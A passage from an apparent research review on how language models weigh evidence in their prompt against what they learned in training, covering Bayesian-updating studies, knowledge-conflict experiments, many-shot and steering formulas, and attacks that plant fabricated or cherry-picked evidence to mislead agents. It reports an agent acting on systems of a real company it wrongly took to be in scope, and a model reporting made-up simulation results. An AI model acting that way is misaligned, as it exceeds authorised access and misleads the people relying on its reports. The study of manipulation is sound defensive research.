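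Neither measurement needs likelihoods, so both work on real tasks, but noisy readings distort them. Suppose a belief stays at 50% and the readings are 45%, 56% and 48%. The belief appears to move without reducing uncertainty, and a high reading tends to precede a lower one, so an agent that updates correctly appears to over-update. Akke and colleagues simulated a perfect Bayesian agent with noisy readings and got a slope of −0.035 where the true value was zero. Their correction relates the update to the reading one step earlier, whose noise is unrelated to the noise in the update. This brought the slope to +0.002, within the margin of error of zero.

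A wrong prior can also make these tests misleading. An agent that updates correctly expects its beliefs to shift in no particular direction, but that expectation is based on its own prior. If it starts out overconfident, good evidence will repeatedly lower its confidence, and correct updating will look like over-updating.

### What counts as the model's belief

Gupta et al. and Samanta et al. infer a model's beliefs from token probabilities, the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word or letter. The method is precise, and Samanta et al. rotated the answer options so that a preference for a particular letter would cancel out. But developers of closed models often don't give access to these probabilities, and the probabilities can differ from what the model believes. For example, if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best guess for any single flip is heads, so a model trained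 to give the best answer may put almost all its probability on "heads" even if it has estimated the 75% correctly.

Asking the model to state a probability works with any model and lets it reason first, but the stated number may not reflect everything the model has worked out. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read hidden facts about a game from a model's internal activity. The probes were more accurate than the model's own statements in four out of five comparisons. A probe shows what information is available inside the model, but the model may not use that information.

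A third approach infers a model's beliefs from what it does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability of an illness in one chat and for a diagnosis in another. If a stated probability of 30% reflects all the model's information about the patients who received it, the ones it diagnoses should be ill about as often as the ones it doesn't. A higher rate of illness among the diagnosed patients would mean that the model's decisions drew on information that the stated probability left out.

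All sixteen combinations of model and medical task failed this test, mostly by modest amounts. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The second test was whether decisions shifted consistently in one direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine combinations and clearly did not in only one. Neither test requires knowing how a model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. Some of the mismatch between decisions and stated probabilities may come from the method. Yamin and colleagues collected the two in separate chats, and random variation in the stated probabilities would produce the same pattern.

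Actions are also an imperfect guide, because a model can believe the right thing and still act badly. An observer who sees only its actions could easily mistake it for a model that ignores evidence. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that their three open models would have earned more in about 95% of simple repeated games by playing the best reply to their internal beliefs. One cause was a preference for whichever action was labeled A. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer closed model, did much better. Playing the best reply to its stated belief would have earned it more in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28% of games with three.

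### Results in opposite directions

Samanta and colleagues gave seven open models 100 flips of coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The reference estimate starts from a uniform prior, so 75 heads in 100 flips should give 76/102, or about 75%. Small models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0% or 100%.

Gupta and colleagues mainly blamed their models' priors, but their fit to the updates was good only after they added a discount factor, which makes older flips count for less. Some forgetting was sensible in this test, because the coin switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through. The fitted factors ranged from 0.91, at which all past flips together count as about eleven, down to 0.31, at which they count as fewer than two. A model with so short a memory is only loosely Bayesian, and it would over-update on every flip of a coin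 whose bias stayed the same.

In ProteinWorld, all five models that Filbry and colleagues tested without reasoning were far from the reference after a few experiments. The newer ones often identified the right protein but gave it too much or too little probability, and the weaker ones did no better than guessing. When the models also chose the experiments, they ended up giving the true protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian program did. With reasoning, the three newer models' divergence from the reference was close to zero, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

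A harder version of ProteinWorld has likelihoods that a solver can only estimate by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it could not run code, it reported made-up simulation results. With a Python tool, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the reference.

Akke and colleagues tested five frontier models on a task closer to real work, in which they searched for the best protein variant, reaction conditions or material over about ten rounds of experiments. The models reasoned before each choice, and another model estimated their beliefs from that reasoning. The models updated too much in every round. The first results shifted their beliefs about three times as much as later results did, and they seemed to keep little of their prior.

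A large first update alone doesn't show that a model over-updates, since a correct reasoner also tends to learn most at the start. The case for over-updating rests on the martingale tests, which a model could also fail because its prior was wrong. But the models also over-updated when the researchers disguised the chemistry as a choice among things such as cars, animals and trees, which left them no chemical knowledge to be wrong about. Over-updating also hurt the models' results. Knowing the real chemistry helped only about as much as one extra round of experiments on average, and the margin of error included zero.

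By contrast, Sobotka and colleagues found that models updated too little late in the session. In their simplest test, the opponent is one of two types, and the prompt describes how each type plays. For example, one type might play A 28% of the time and the other 63%, so each A makes the second type 2.25 times more likely relative to the first. The internal beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B moved by about the right amount in early rounds but too little in later ones. By round ten, the correlation between its updates and the warranted ones had fallen to less than half its starting value. Updates to stated beliefs also became less accurate, including in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the decline was slower in these two models, which reasoned before answering.

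*Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (Ilanyan and Jain) tested Llama-3.1-70B on poker. It compared 1,084 of the model's beliefs about an opponent's hand with two references, one based only on the cards and one that also took account of the opponent's actions. The model's updates were three to six times too large, yet its beliefs stayed slightly closer to the cards-only reference, which suggests it made little use of the betting. It gave "trash" hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. The correlation between its updates and the warranted ones was about 0.06, so its large updates were almost unrelated to the evidence.

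| Study | Models | Source of beliefs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | open, up to 12 billion parameters | token probabilities | biased priors, short memory |
| Samanta and colleagues | open, 3 to 70 billion parameters | token probabilities | small models move too little, larger ones often too much |
| Filbry and colleagues | mostly open, about 15 to 35 billion parameters; Gemini 2.5 Pro | mainly stated probabilities | poor without reasoning, close to correct with it |
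| Akke and colleagues | five frontier models | reasoning text and actions | too much, especially at first |
| Sobotka and colleagues | three open models; three closed ones for stated beliefs | probes and stated probabilities | about right early, too little later |
| Ilanyan and Jain | Llama-3.1-70B | elicited beliefs about hands | too large and almost unrelated to the evidence |

### Explaining the disagreement

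Some of the conflict is about definitions. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the actual updates' size to the warranted updates' size. For the poker study, that is roughly 0.06 times a number between 3 and 6, or about 0.2 to 0.4. The same updates are several times too large when measured by size but far too small when measured by slope. A report that a model over-updates should also give the correlation, because when it is low, neither "too much" nor "too little" describes the updates well.

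Llama 3.1 70B made updates of about the right size early in the repeated games but almost random ones in poker, so the model can't be the whole explanation. In the repeated games, the prompt gave the opponent's possible habits, so the model could read the likelihoods from it, while in poker it had to work out what a bet revealed about a hand.

Reasoning also seems to help less when a model has to judge for itself how strong the evidence is, as an agent at work usually must. Filbry and colleagues have strong evidence that reasoning helps, because they tested the same models with it on and off. But ProteinWorld supplies every likelihood, so the models only had to do the calculation. The models in the biochemical study weren't told how much a single result should count, and they over-updated even though they reasoned too. In 20 Questions, where the models supplied their own likelihoods, reasoning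 helped a great deal, but even the best model stayed mostly consistent for only about ten questions.

The length of the session explains more. Akke and colleagues and Sobotka and colleagues both found strong early updates and weaker later ones, and they disagree mainly about what the correct level is. The later updates may look weak partly because of the percentage scale. Once the odds reach 1,000 to 1, another doubling should take a model from 99.9% to 99.95%. A model that answers "99%" both times hasn't updated in log odds, though this mistake would rarely matter. Whether the session brings new data also matters. Akke and colleagues contrast their result with He and colleagues' finding that models became entrenched when they kept reasoning about a question without new data. Noisy readings can't explain that finding, because noise makes a model appear to over-update.

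How researchers infer a model's beliefs can affect the results in some of the studies. The larger models' overshoot on coins could partly reflect a tendency to name the likelier side. In the biochemical study, the method made little difference. Beliefs inferred from the models' reasoning correlated at 0.76 with those inferred from their choices, and both showed over-updating.

Model size and generation have no consistent effect on updating. Imran and colleagues found that larger and more capable models updated more coherently, but they tested only models with no training beyond pretraining. Gupta and colleagues saw no clear benefit from size up to 12 billion parameters. In the BayesBench coin test, larger models distinguished the coins better and then overshot. Larger models were also better at inferring a film viewer's type from past ratings, but that didn't reliably improve their predictions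 of the viewer's next rating.

Both coin studies, the poker study and all of Sobotka and colleagues' findings from internal activity rely on small or old models. Their finding that updates weaken over a long interaction has wider support, because it also appeared in the stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Frontier models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4, over-updated on early results, but the evidence comes only from searches with a small budget of experiments. Developers of agents therefore have reason to test whether the first few results in a session override too much of what the model knew, and whether strong evidence still changes its beliefs fifty steps later.

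## Predicting whether context or training will win

The tests described so far measure how far a model has moved after it happens. Developers would also like to predict whether an agent will follow what it reads or what it learned in training. Researchers have mostly studied two kinds of conflict: a single document that contradicts a known fact, and a long run of examples that goes against a trained habit. The effect of the examples follows a fairly regular curve, but the effect of a document depends so heavily on how the prompt is put together that only rough predictions are possible.

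### Why the early studies disagreed

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and swapped the answer for another name. One edited passage stated that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When the researchers asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". Larger models did this more. On questions like those in their training set, the trained answer's share rose from under 15% in a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% in one with 11 billion. (The share leaves out answers that matched neither name.)

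Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, reported nearly the opposite. (They are not the team behind the Bayesian account of in-context learning.) They had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a false answer, for example that Jeff Dean was chief scientist of Google DeepMind, rather than swapping names. Models usually followed the passage. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), models held to their training about 47% of the time in the 2021 study and followed the document about 96% of the time in the 2023 one.

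The gap came from differences in the passages. Newer models don't explain it, because Xie, Zhang and colleagues also tried name-swapping on ChatGPT and GPT-4, and both mostly kept their trained answers. One swapped passage called London the capital of the USA and said it had the Washington Monument. This looks like a botched edit, and it is hardly more probable if London is the capital than if it isn't (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so a model that ignores it is updating correctly. A fluent passage gives no such sign of error.

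Models also learn during training how far to trust documents. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained with less relevant passages relied on memory more often, which makes sense if those passages were often useless. Adding name-swapped passages to the training data cut the share of memorised answers on familiar questions from 27–30% to under 3%. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), models trained with many passages per question kept the memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time on one question set and less than 8.5% on another.

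Xie, Zhang and colleagues also gave models one passage supporting the trained answer and one contradicting it. The models tended to keep the trained answer. The researchers call this confirmation bias, which may be too harsh. If the two passages are equally good, they cancel out, and a correct reasoner keeps its prior. The models would be biased only if they gave the supporting passage more weight than it deserved.

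### One false sentence in three settings

In the May 2026 study, Jeripity Venkata argues that much of the remaining disagreement comes from comparing three different situations, which he calls regimes. The prompt may present a document by itself, present it against an answer the model has already given, or specify which source to use. He tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about who directed or wrote something. The questions fell into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

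Each question came with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. In the first setting, the prompt contained only the false sentence and the question. In the second, the conversation included the model's earlier answer as its previous turn, and the user then presented the false sentence and asked again. The third setting used 100 of the questions, and the prompt told the model either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge. The table shows the share of answers that followed the false sentence.

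| Model | Sentence alone | After own answer, all facts | After own answer, obscure facts | After own answer, famous facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 72.5% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53.4% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

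The instruction made the biggest difference. Every model followed the document essentially every time when told to use only the document, but 6–71% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. Gemini hardly resisted the document after giving its own answer, yet it resisted well when instructed to, so it defers by default even though it can still retrieve what it knows. How well known a fact was also mattered, though mainly after the model had given its own answer. When the sentence stood alone, only Llama was much less willing to give up famous facts than obscure ones.

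The study is limited by having one author and a narrow set of questions. Claude also answered only 52% of the questions correctly without help, and DeepSeek only 40%, so in about half the cases where they followed the false sentence, they had no correct answer to override. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the results, though. In a variant where the prompt only reported the model's earlier answer, Claude followed the false sentence 93% of the time when it knew the truth and 95% when it didn't. Knowing the truth made more difference for Llama, which followed the false sentence 57% of the time when it knew and 83% when it didn't.

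The settings also differed in wording. After the model's own answer, the user's message began "New source disagrees", a warning that the sentence-alone prompt lacked. Claude's drop from 99.1% to 85.1% could come from the warning, its earlier commitment, or both. According to the theory, a document's quality matters most when the document stands alone. Jeripity Venkata didn't vary quality, so the evidence for this comes from the older studies.

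### When the document should win

High rates of following aren't necessarily a mistake. Suppose the document and the model's memory each give one answer, the answers differ, and both sources make honest, unrelated errors that could land on any wrong name. If we leave out the chance that both are wrong, Bayes' rule reduces to a comparison of track records:

odds for the document's answer = (odds that such documents are right) / (odds that the model's memory is right)

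If documents of this kind are right 95% of the time (an invented figure), the odds that one is right are 19 to 1. If the model's memory is right 52% of the time, the odds for the document fall to about 17.5 to 1, and the model should still follow it. If its memory is right 99% of the time, as it might be for a very famous film, the odds are 19 to 99, which makes the document's answer only 16% probable. Claude's 95% on obscure facts may be close to correct, while its 72% on famous ones looks like over-updating.

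The rule also implies that a document should win more often on facts that change, because a model's memory of them goes out of date. For example, a document should override the name of a pandas function more readily than the capital of France. Models seem to do the reverse. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that changeable and disputed facts were the hardest to override with a document, and that changeability predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata couldn't reproduce this. In his questions, popularity predicted resistance, but the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry didn't. However, he asked about facts such as who directed an old film, which don't change however often people edit the entry, so his test provides little evidence about facts that do.

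### Belief or compliance

A prompt with one statement and one question about it resembles a reading exercise, where the right answer is whatever the text says. A model that answers "David Nutter" may have concluded that Nutter directed the film, or it may only be reporting the sentence. The instruction experiment supports the second explanation for the three closed models. Claude went from following the false sentence every time to following it 8% of the time while the sentence stayed in the prompt, so the sentence hadn't replaced what Claude knew.

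The experiment doesn't cleanly test belief, though, because the prompt that told models to use their own knowledge also warned that the document might contain errors. That warning is evidence about the document, so the prompt should lower a reasoner's confidence in the claim as well as change its task. Telling models to use their own knowledge may also fail when the document is more plausible. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2025 study by Sun, Bai and Dredze in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for trained knowledge fell from 89% to 34% when the prompt contained a highly plausible contradiction.

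Another approach is to look for signs that the model noticed the conflict. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) used only questions that all five of their models could reliably answer, to avoid the problem of missing knowledge. They added a document that argued for a wrong answer, and asked each model for a short justification and a choice. On most question sets, the models chose the document's answer more often than not. They mentioned that the document conflicted with what they knew in only about a third of responses. They were misled most often on the psychology questions, where they also mentioned the conflict least often.

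Models that flagged the conflict usually kept the right answer. Some, especially Gemini and Qwen, flagged it and then gave the document's answer anyway, which looks like compliance. Gemini and the two open models also mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification the user would see. Most wrong answers showed no sign of a conflict and are harder to interpret, since the model may have accepted the claim, failed to compare it with what it had learned in training, or detected the conflict without mentioning it.

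What counts as a good response also depends on the task. When Luo and colleagues put the same false claims into realistic writing tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to complete the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused when the stakes were high. A quiz that records only the model's answer choice would not show this difference. It is also a poor predictor of whether an agent would act on the claim, for instance by rewriting a company's records to match it.

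### Wording, repetition and the choice of model

The way someone phrases a claim can indicate how reliable it is. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" is weaker evidence than an official source making the same statement. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested whether models' answers reflect such differences. They wrote each of 3,462 false claims in 19 styles and analysed the answers of 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, including only facts that each model had already learned.

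Appeals to authority persuaded models more than average, while "might be" and reports of what somebody believes persuaded them less, which makes sense. But some styles that add no evidence were also persuasive. Claims addressed to a small child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London") were among the most persuasive, as were commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France". Sentences beginning "Suppose" also ranked high, but a supposition doesn't assert anything, so a model that answers "London" after one is probably just going along with the premise.

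The wording of the question can affect a model's answer even more than the wording of the claim. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital in this format, but did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead. The models received raw text without their usual chat format and could answer in only a few words, so chat assistants may be more consistent. Still, a claim that a model "follows context" is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt used to test it.

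Repetition is a clearer case of over-updating, because a second copy of a sentence contains no new information. Writing the false sentence twice still raised the rate at which models followed it to 85–97% for every model in Pythia, an older open family with up to 12 billion parameters. When the sentence was changed to "The capital of Poland is *not* London", the smallest Pythia model favoured London almost as often as before. That model seems to copy a prominent name regardless of what the sentence says about it.

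The three studies that compared model sizes mostly found that larger models hold to their training more. That trend doesn't simply extend to frontier models, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed a lone false sentence in their context almost every time. Facts about frequently mentioned countries were harder to override in 17 of the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, but not in the largest one. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, pushed the Qwen3 models about 13 percentage points towards the context and the Ministral-3 Instruct models about 21 points towards memory. Developers therefore have to test their chosen model with the prompts they plan to use.

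### Many examples against a trained tendency

Adding more documents shifts a model's answers gradually. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B one to eight passages that contradicted a fact. The share of answers that followed the passages rose from 49% to 74%, while the share that kept the trained answer fell from 34% to 17%. The odds in favour of the passages rose from about 1.5 to 4.3, so each additional passage multiplied the odds by about 1.17 on average.

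Bigelow and colleagues give a formula for the same kind of slow accumulation, based on their experiments with prompts full of examples of a personality:

log posterior odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here *b* is the log prior odds, which is negative when training has made the behaviour unlikely, and *N* is the number of examples. The constant γ sets how much evidence the examples carry. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose value. If α were 0, every example would count in full, as Bayes' rule requires for independent examples.

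The exponent comes from earlier findings that a model's surprisal on each new example falls as a power of the number of examples it has seen. If the *n*th example contributes an amount proportional to n^(−α), the contributions of *N* examples add up to roughly N^(1−α)/(1−α), and γ absorbs the constants. Giving later examples somewhat less weight is reasonable because examples in one prompt are rarely independent.

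The model becomes more likely than not to show the behaviour when the log odds pass zero. Solving for *N* gives the tipping point:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the formula becomes (−b)². Overturning a tendency takes 36 examples when b = −6 (a starting probability of about 0.25%) and 9 when b = −3 (about 5%), so halving the log prior odds cuts the number of examples to a quarter.

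| Examples | Probability of the new behaviour, b = −6 | Probability, b = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 9 | 5% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 73% |
| 36 | 50% | 95% |
| 64 | 88% | 99% |
| 100 | 98% | 99.9% |

The probabilities follow the S-shaped curve already described, changing fastest near 50%, so behaviour can switch suddenly without any special mechanism inside the model. A developer who tests the stronger tendency with nine examples would see the new behaviour 5% of the time and might call the model stable, even though the behaviour would appear 88% of the time with 64 examples.

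The prediction is very sensitive to α. If examples didn't lose value, 6 would be enough to overturn the stronger tendency. With α = 0.75, it would take 1,296. Developers can't determine these constants from a model's training, so they have to estimate them by running the model with different numbers of examples.

Steering adds another term. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text, and steering means adding a chosen pattern to them. To make the pattern, Bigelow and colleagues subtracted the average activations for answers that didn't fit a personality from the average for answers that did. Adding it with strength *m* changed the log odds by a fixed amount per unit of strength, *a*, however many examples the prompt held:

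log posterior odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

In the worked case, steering with am = 3 raises b from −6 to −3, so the tipping point falls from 36 examples to 9. Equally strong steering in the opposite direction raises it to 81. With no examples, steering with am = 3 raises the probability from 0.2% to 5%, and with 36 examples it raises it from 50% to 95%. An intervention that appears harmless on a short prompt can therefore have a large effect on a long one.

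Predicted and observed tipping points correlated at 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, and at 0.91 or higher in two other models of similar size. The researchers predicted tipping points for steering strengths they had left out when fitting the formula, but they had already measured the same tendency at other strengths. Their results therefore show that the formula can fill gaps in measurements, but not that it can forecast a tendency nobody has tested. The formula describes averages over many prompts, and it fails under very strong steering, which pushes answers towards 50%. Llama-3.1-70B fitted the same curve but switched after only a few examples, so tipping points from small models may be far too high for large ones.

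Flipped-label experiments conflict more strongly with what a model has learned in training. Bigelow and colleagues used a task from Agarwal and colleagues' 2024 work on very long prompts, in which sentences from financial news are given labels that don't have their usual meanings. Good news might carry the label "negative", for instance, so the model has to set aside the ordinary meanings of the words to match the examples. Llama needed many more examples for this than for the personalities, but the formula still fitted well, with a correlation of 0.96. A model that gives the flipped labels has correctly learned how this prompt uses the words, without necessarily concluding that good news is bad.

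It is less clear what sets the prior *b*. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Belief or Circuitry?* that a model starts out more sceptical of complicated patterns. They arranged sixteen words in a ring or a four-by-four grid, wrote text in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours, and asked Llama-3.1-8B to predict the next word. The model needed more text to settle on the grid, which takes 96 bits to describe, than on the ring, which takes 64. But the grid also has 24 links between words, compared with the ring's 16, so it takes more text to show them all. With only two patterns, the experiment can't separate the effect of complexity from that of the number of links.

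### What happens inside the model

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another. According to Jeripity Venkata, Jin and colleagues (2024) found that some heads mainly bring up trained facts, while others mainly carry information from the prompt. Researchers call the first kind memory heads and the second kind context heads. Judging by the names, switching off the memory heads would be an easy way to make a model rely more on its documents.

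According to Fouilhé and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2025) found that attention heads can switch between favoring context and favoring training when the degree of conflict changes only slightly. Switching off a given head may therefore help with one prompt and hurt with another. Li and colleagues also found that the effects of several such changes don't necessarily add up. Fouilhé and colleagues tested where in the network a model's preference becomes readable from its activations. In every model family they tested, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

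Steering the activations as a whole has worked more consistently than changing single heads. Lou and colleagues compared a model's average activations for a question alone with those for the same question after a contradicting passage. Adding or subtracting the difference moved answers towards memory or towards the passage. Steering Gemma-2-9B towards memory raised the share of answers that matched its training from 33% to 81%. Although the steering direction came from simple factual conflicts, using it to move Llama-3.1-8B towards the context also raised the model's score on a test with retrieved documents from 62% to 82%. Steering the activations as a whole may work more consistently because many components contribute to the same overall preference, even as their individual roles shift.

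Steering lowered accuracy on known facts from 100% to between 81% and 98%, depending on the direction and the question set, when nothing in the prompt conflicted with the model's knowledge. On another set of factual conflicts, a direction learned elsewhere had almost no effect. Lou and colleagues describe the method as a useful control but not the complete mechanism. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which customers of closed models don't have.

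Researchers also disagree about whether in-context learning involves any inference or only copying, in which attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeat what followed it. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that Llama-3.1-8B does both. When they mixed text from the ring and the grid in equal parts, the activations represented the two patterns separately, whereas they would expect pure copying to produce a single blend. Transplanting late activations from a run on one pattern into a run on the other transferred the preference almost completely, including for links that the second text had never shown. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the first run had probably seen those links and could have copied them. If the model does use both processes, copying would help explain why repeating a sentence can sway it without adding evidence.

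## Judging evidence that may be planted, selected or merely insisted on

The experiments on conflicting documents tested whether models follow a text, but mostly did not examine who wrote it or why. At work, an agent also reads text that somebody wrote or selected to change its mind. A web page may contain invented facts, a set of true reports may leave out all contrary evidence, and a user may keep repeating a claim without supporting it. The value of such text as evidence depends on how it reached the agent, which the text may not show.

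### How much an unreliable channel can prove

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and an email from one of them gives new bank details. The chance of a real change that week is one in a thousand. There is also a 5% chance that a fraudster controls the supplier's email account, and a fraudster would certainly announce a change. If the supplier always announces real changes and never invents them, the email is certain to come if the claim is true, and has a 5% chance of coming if it is false. (These numbers are invented too.)

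likelihood ratio = 1 / 0.05 = 20
posterior odds = 1/999 × 20 ≈ 0.02
posterior probability ≈ 2%

An email's likelihood ratio can't exceed one divided by the chance that the email would arrive even if its claim were false. More polished or urgent wording doesn't raise that limit, because a fraudster can write anything a real supplier can.

A second email from the same account is no further evidence for the claim. If the claim is false, a fraudster must have sent the first email and would send the second too. Confirming the claim by calling a number already on file does strengthen the evidence, provided that a fraudster who controls the email account is no more likely than anyone else to control the phone line.

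| Evidence for the change | Likelihood ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One email, or ten from the same account | 20 | 2% |
| Email and phone, each with its own 5% risk | 400 | 29% |
| Email, phone and a third independent channel | 8,000 | 89% |
| Any number of channels, with a 1% chance that one fraudster controls them all | at most 100 | at most 9% |

With a 2% chance that the account change is real, the agent shouldn't send money to the new account. But it should phone to check whether the email is right, because a real change is now about twenty times as likely as before and a call takes little effort.

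The discount is this large only because a fraudster would make this claim. If whoever controlled the account were equally likely to send any of a thousand false stories, the chance of receiving any given one would be 0.005%. The likelihood ratio would then be about 19,000, and a claim with a prior probability of one in a thousand would rise to 95%. An agent can therefore believe many surprising reports from an imperfect channel, and should suspect only those that somebody would gain by planting. An email saying that the bank details have *not* changed needs no such discount, because this fraudster would never send it.

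### Fabricated evidence

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how far invented evidence shifts models' beliefs. They had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 false claims based on real news articles. Some were obviously wrong, and others differed only subtly from the article. GPT-4.1 then drafted three short pieces of supporting evidence for each claim, and criticised and rewrote them over several rounds. In the resulting test, called MisBelief, models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5.

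Without any evidence, GPT-5 gave the subtle falsehoods an average rating of 1.94. The first drafts of the evidence lowered it to 1.72, which suggests that GPT-5 could recognise weak evidence. After three rounds of revision, the rating rose to 3.91.

A careful reader with no other sources would share some of that rise. The prompt asked for a judgement based on the evidence provided, and didn't warn that it might be false. Two experts who read a sample without looking anything up rated 89.5% of it as at least moderately credible. To put a rough number on it, let 1 on the scale stand for 0%, 5 for 100%, and the ratings between them for evenly spaced probabilities. GPT-5 then went from 24% to 73%, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 9. The same ceiling as for the emails shows when such a move would be justified:

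| Chance that such evidence would turn up for a false claim | Highest justified rating, starting from 1.94 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 100% | 1.9 |

GPT-5's rating would be reasonable if false claims came with evidence this good about 11% of the time. That figure is rather low for unsourced snippets that anyone could produce with a language model, but it isn't absurd. In the experiment the true figure was 100%, which GPT-5 had no way of knowing. The starting rating of 1.94 is also doubtful. The researchers got it by using the same prompt with the evidence left blank, so it may partly reflect the missing evidence.

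The obviously false claims are stronger evidence of over-updating. GPT-5's rating of them rose from 1.19 to 2.86, a likelihood ratio of about 17 on the same rough scale, even though what it learned in training should have been enough to reject many of them.

Qwen-turbo, the only model the researchers tested both with and without reasoning, did worse with it, rating the subtle falsehoods 4.05 rather than 3.36. Reasoning had brought models close to the correct answer in ProteinWorld, but there the prompt supplied accurate likelihoods. A model that accepts fabricated evidence can reason correctly from it to a false conclusion.

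The false beliefs sometimes carried over into advice. Wan and colleagues wrote 800 everyday questions related to the claims, and GPT-5 changed its recommendation on 29% of them after seeing the evidence. They used only claims on which the evidence had already fooled GPT-5, so the rate over all claims would be lower.

### True facts that mislead

Someone can also mislead an agent without telling it anything false. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) built social media feeds from true reports about six public events. An automated system chose and arranged them to suggest a rumour without stating it as fact. In a feed about a Sydney café siege, a count of 13 people appeared among reports about hostages, and a model concluded there were 13 hostages. Another feed placed a police officer at the start of the Charlie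 Hebdo attack in Paris and later reported his death, and the model inferred that he was the first victim.

Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the 1,090 rumours. The newest, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 42%. None of the fourteen was a frontier model by late 2026, so current agents may do better. Some of the rumours were unverified and may have been true, but the evidence in the feeds didn't show that they were.

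An agent should consider how a set of posts was selected, not just judge each post separately. Suppose a rumour has a prior probability of 1%, and a feed contains seven posts, each twice as likely to appear if the rumour is true as if it is false. If the posts are a random, independent sample, the likelihood ratio is 2⁷ = 128 and the probability rises to 56%. If somebody searched thousands of posts for seven that fit, they would probably have found them whether or not the rumour was true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays near 1%.

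Adding more readers doesn't help if they all read the same feed, because their reports still come from a single source. When Hu and colleagues took a majority vote among five runs of the same model, the vote still accepted 60–75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge model that saw the feed and all five reports accepted 58–70%.

Finding the posts that influence a model most doesn't solve the problem either. Deleting the most influential post reversed the verdict in 15.5% of the misleading feeds, compared with 4.8% for a random post. But individual posts differed in influence just as much when the researchers built feeds whose conclusions followed from the evidence. A post can sway a model because it is decisive evidence or because it prompts the model to guess.

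An agent can make this mistake even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Hu and colleagues mention an incident Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which a Claude agent mistook a real company for part of an authorised security exercise. The company's name resembled the fictional target's, and the agent could reach its systems from the exercise network. Both observations were true, but neither showed that the company had agreed to take part.

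### The order of evidence, and findings that don't fit

Whoever controls the order in which true evidence appears can also affect the outcome. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, gave nine models 1,050 published medical cases, one finding at a time. After each finding, the model could wait for more or commit to one of ten diagnoses. Three other models had marked the point in each case at which the findings ruled out all but one diagnosis.

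Reordering the findings before that point changed the outcome in 29–53% of cases, depending on the model, partly because models often committed too soon. The seven models tested with extended reasoning committed before the marked point in at least 94% of cases, so the findings that came first strongly influenced the outcome. When a model reached the marked point in both orderings, its probabilities for the ten diagnoses were nearly identical, but it still often acted differently.

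In 318 of the cases, Feng and colleagues inserted an invented finding that pointed to a wrong diagnosis. A strong version of the finding lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points compared with a weak version. Models still gave the wrong diagnosis extra probability after all the genuine findings had arrived. A strong misleading finding also shifted their beliefs when it came after the marked point.

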